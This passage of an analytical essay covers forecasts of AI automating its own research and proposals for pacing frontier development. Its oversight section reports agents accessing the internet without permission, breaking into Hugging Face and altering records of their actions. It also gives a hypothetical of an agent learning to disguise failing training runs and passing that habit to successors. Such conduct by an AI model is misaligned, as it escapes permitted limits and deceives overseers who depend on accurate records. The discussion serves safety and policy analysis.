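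Unlike running more copies, faster thinking can shorten a chain of dependent steps, but it speeds up only part of each step. If half of each day-long step is spent thinking and half running the experiment, a system that thinks 30 times as fast finishes the 20 steps in a little over ten days. Going faster still would require shorter experiments or a plan with fewer dependent steps. A very capable system might well find such a plan, since a better researcher can sometimes skip an experiment by predicting its result.

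The argument supports a delay more than a permanent barrier, and it applies mainly to technology. A LessWrong post with the same title points out that it doesn't rule out explosive economic growth, in which robots take over physical work. Adding a second factory can double the output of goods without waiting for the first to finish.

### Lambert's case for gradual progress

Lambert, who trains language models, expects several of these limits to apply together. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, he agrees that AI is now central to building better AI. But he thinks more and more of the benefit will be lost as companies add agents and chips, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He expects AI to automate the engineering and then the simpler research, and says this won't be enough for a fast takeoff.

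His main reason is that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. Some necessary discoveries also come from luck. When his team built the model Tülu 3, a small set of exercises in following instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning, and no score would have led an agent to look there.

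Lambert also thinks people will run out of useful work to give the agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 good tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem. The levelling off he predicts had not appeared in OpenAI's figures by the summer of 2026, when its agents' running time was still rising fast.

Finally, he argues that people will keep control of the money. Companies may let agents spend less than a million dollars a day on small improvements, but he doubts they would let them control billions of dollars' worth of compute. This is a prediction about companies' choices, which competition could change.

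A reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction Lambert describes is permanent or "just today's bottleneck". The question is fair because most of his examples concern what present models do badly. A reader of his 2025 essay, who thought a rapid explosion likely, replied at greater length that *AI 2027* already assumes much of what Lambert says. In that scenario, perfect AI programmers make research only about five times as fast, and people working without their help would need about five more years to build AI that can do all of AI research. The reader expected an even smaller speedup, of about three times.

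According to this reply, very large gains come only when AI is better than people at the whole job, including the messy data work. A fifth of the company's compute could then run 200,000 copies, each working 40 times as fast as a person, and research would go about 25 times as fast. Lambert's evidence about programmers and single scores doesn't count against this claim. The disagreement is about whether, and how soon, AI will acquire the intuition he describes.

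In 2025 Lambert predicted that AI would make a lot of progress but that it would not be "an obvious acceleration". The evidence since then is mixed. METR's staff found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of many benchmarks had recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before. That counts against his prediction, although other analyses of the same scores put the figure as low as 1.1. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, on which he expects AI to do well.

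A better test of Lambert's view would be to let agents do the last few per cent of post-training on a leading model, improving one ability without harming the rest. An agent that updates its own weights faces the same problem every time it learns something, so progress on continual learning would also be evidence against his main reason for expecting gradual change.

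## What forecasters expect, and what deliberate slowing could do

Lambert expects the limits on research to keep progress gradual, while *AI 2027* describes AI overcoming them within about a year. To predict a date, a forecaster has to estimate how strong these limits are together. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed attempt. It has also revised its forecasts several times, so readers can see what changed its members' minds.

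### From coding to judgement to feedback

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's graph of task lengths to the length that the forecasters guess would be enough. It then moves the resulting date later to account for slower growth in chips or staff, and earlier to account for AI's own help with research.

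The second stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", whose research judgement matches the best human researcher's. Automated coding isn't enough to achieve this, because a company that can program any experiment instantly still has to decide which ones to run on its limited chips. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's judgement is when coding becomes automatic and how quickly it improves after that.

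In the third stage, AI does all the research and its gains feed back into more research. As AI's judgement improves, it learns more from each experiment, but useful ideas also become harder to find. If judgement improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can arrive within months. If it doesn't, the intelligence explosion dies out and further progress has to wait for more chips. Progress in this model comes mostly from better judgement, rather than from the efficiency gains that drive Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

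Data supports only some of the model's settings. Each forecaster guesses the rest, then adjusts the result for whatever they think the model leaves out.

### Eleven months of revisions

In December 2025, the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding, and less came from new evidence. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the median date for an automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of the automated coder, and a 60% chance within three years.

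Forecasts then moved earlier. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had changed his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had changed his by a similar amount. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

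By August, the group had lost confidence in task length as its main guide, because nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method assumes that the excess of the speed-up over one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the automated coder at about May 2028. If the excess doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be about November 2027.

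Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single influence on their new forecasts. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task will arrive before 2028.

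They tried several simpler extrapolations as a check. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's index of how much work Claude leads gave late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. The median was February 2027 among the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate.

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company. The February date also assumes that METR's estimate is correct, although that estimate is fragile. If METR's method would produce such a high figure half the time when it was true and a tenth of the time when it wasn't, a forecaster who initially gave the figure a 4% chance of being true should raise that to only about 17%. Lifland and his co-authors concluded instead that their model had been wrong. That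 is reasonable for a model built largely on guesses, but it means the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain measurement.

Others moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that the lack of continual learning would hold AI back, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, long the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

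### Different milestones, and a real disagreement

Forecasts that look contradictory sometimes concern different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. A company reaches a slightly different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That company might still get better results by keeping some people involved, so Clark's milestone could come later.

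The slowest forecasts come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026 after polling experts and people with strong forecasting records in April and May.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers alone | Probably in 2027 |
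| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century |

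The last two milestones are fairly similar. The panel's milestone requires AI to succeed in every such occupation, but sets a lower standard within each. So different definitions can't explain most of a gap of about twenty years. The panel answered before METR's assessment, which may explain some of the gap. The forecasts by Lifland and his colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The rest looks like disagreement about whether AI that automates its own research would soon become good at everyone else's work.

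Anthropic describes three possible futures for AI research but gives no dates. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because research judgement doesn't come from more compute and data, or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, the company expects large changes as existing models spread. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their successors themselves, and the pace depends mainly on compute.

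Anthropic thinks things are probably heading toward the second future, and calls the first unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving. That is weak evidence against an eventual stall, since growth can look exponential until shortly before it levels off. Lambert expects something close to the second future.

### What researchers said in interviews

Forecasts give dates but often don't explain why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what might stop it, what companies would do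 with such systems, and which risks and rules mattered.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described AI first helping with code, then taking over parts of the research, and finally running whole projects. Researchers at the companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough for the last step, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

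The researchers also had explanations for the split. Some said that people at the companies had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong one after another, and that their employers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics, by contrast, work in a culture that rewards scepticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank. Others pointed out that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true, and none shows which side is right.

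The study is more useful for its arguments than for its percentages. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers had sought people working on self-improvement or related subjects, including continual learning. The interviews also predate most of the evidence from inside the companies.

Twenty people gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can do AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep the models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

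### Why the pace matters for oversight

The pace depends on decisions by companies and governments as well as on the limits on research. Companies choose how many chips to use for research and how soon to start using a new model, and governments can restrict both. The forecasts in the group's August update assume that development goes as fast as technology allows, so a date of 2027 applies to the case where nobody deliberately slows it.

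A faster pace leaves less time to find faults in each system before it helps build the next. Chan and colleagues also expect people to get somewhat worse at finding faults as they do less of the research, because they will have fewer chances to notice problems and less practice fixing them. A system with the wrong goals could then "poison" its successors.

Suppose the agent that repairs training runs was rewarded when runs looked healthy, and so learned to make failing runs look healthy. A successor trained on its repair logs and demonstrations would learn to disguise failures as well as repair them.

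Less time for testing can let more faults pass from one system to the next. Suppose each round introduces ten new faults. If testing finds half of all the faults present, the number passed on settles at ten. If faster rounds leave time to find only a fifth, it settles at 40. This assumes that old faults don't produce new ones or interfere with the tests. If they did, the number might never settle. Anthropic also describes this possibility, in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models becomes more frequent and harder to understand with each successor, until people lose control.

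Companies already have trouble containing their systems. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests. The agents set up a message board, accessed the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter records of their actions. Agents that try to alter records in a test might also do so in a research project, though this incident didn't involve building a successor.

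Speed could also help with safety, since AI can look for faults as well as create more capable systems. Chan and colleagues think defences might keep up in computer security, where both attack and defence are mostly digital. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

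### Six weeks that cost two or three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law and some voluntary steps. He still opposes a complete stop, because he thinks AI can be built safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

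Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no incident prompted the decision. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

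Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the new model will benefit from them when its training starts. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given.

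Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. In 42 days, the company could have done about 44.5 days' worth of research at the old pace, so using the old model for that time puts it about two and a half days behind. The loss would be much larger if the new model were a far better researcher than the old one, which is what people who expect a sudden takeoff predict for later rounds.

That also helps explain why a shorter wait can achieve more if a company repeats it. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout a takeoff would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and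 estimates that superintelligence would be delayed by 126 days with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day wait. The delays accumulate because each new AI model starts work late, but research continues in the meantime with a model that is only slightly worse.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if superintelligence were six generations of models away, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

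Continual learning also makes the waiting period harder to apply. The period begins when a company finishes training a model, but a system that updates its weights every day never finishes training. Lifland's estimates for the longer waits assume that the rule covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. If a company could apply daily updates without waiting, the rule would slow the building of new models but not the daily updates, which are the fastest loop.

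### Rules that would slow the research itself

Limiting research can achieve more than waiting between models. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors check the figures, and that no company use more than 15% of its compute to make AI more capable. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

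In their example, a company without the cap spends 64% of its compute on this research, so the cap would cut that compute by a factor of about 4.3. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's model, discoveries would come about half as fast if the amount of research labour stayed the same. If AI systems did nearly all the labour and the cap covered the chips they run on, discoveries would come about a quarter as fast. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research. Larsen and Dean don't think one year would be enough, and want governments to use that year to negotiate a more lasting arrangement.

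Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, where *L* is the model's average loss, so a model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Companies would agree not to build models with a perplexity below some value until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. Pachocki notes that the measure misses progress outside pretraining, which would include most of what a system learned on the job.

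Another approach is to let development continue until auditors find a particular model unsafe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that this may slow development too late. He also points out that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of doing great harm is safe, so companies under pressure to continue might get approval with weak arguments.

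Chan and colleagues start with information, because governments can't limit a process they can't see. They want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report:

- how much of their research AI does, and how fast their models and methods are improving
- how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, and what slows them down
- how they supervise the AI systems that do research, and what has gone wrong with them

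They say existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that a company uses only for its own research or don't specify what to report. Outside evaluators could also test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

They also suggest that governments prepare limits on how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. A limit on capability gains would apply however the gains came about, so unlike a limit on pretraining, it could cover a system that learns continually. But it would need a good measure of capability, and the existing measures already work poorly for the newest models. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed described a related problem with fixed "red lines": the more precisely a rule defines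 its threshold, the less it has to do with the actual danger. Almost all the researchers supported more transparency but were divided over red lines.

### Competition and the power to set the pace

The usual objection to slowing down is that other developers won't. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. But training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could get ahead.

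Lifland, by contrast, thinks the American lead is far too short for a purely American slowdown to be enough, because making the risks very small would take many years. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American limits would still be a useful start. Chinese companies learn from American models, and might steal them, so weaker American models would slow China down too. This would reduce the disadvantage of going first but wouldn't remove it, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

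A company could also pause alone without committing itself to stay paused. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and start again if the others don't follow. The company would risk a few months of its lead rather than its whole position. Irving also disputes the blogger Scott Alexander's claim that it is easier to get companies to promise a conditional pause than to get them to pause. He argues that such a promise would commit them to acting on ambiguous evidence from game theory, which companies seldom do.

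Outsiders would need a way to tell whether a pause was real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Nothing Anthropic has published rules this out. Audited figures on the company's chip use, as Larsen and Dean propose, could settle the question.

The remaining objections concern who would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning. A slowdown that held every company at its present level would benefit the leader. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except one it favoured, and some researchers in the interview study feared that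 enforcement would require authoritarian levels of surveillance.

The same danger exists without a law, because a company that got far ahead through self-improvement might become too powerful for anyone to check. Clear rules that apply to every leading developer, with auditors independent of both the companies and the government, would make favouritism harder. They would take time to set up, and Chan and colleagues argue that such preparations have to be made before an intelligence explosion starts.
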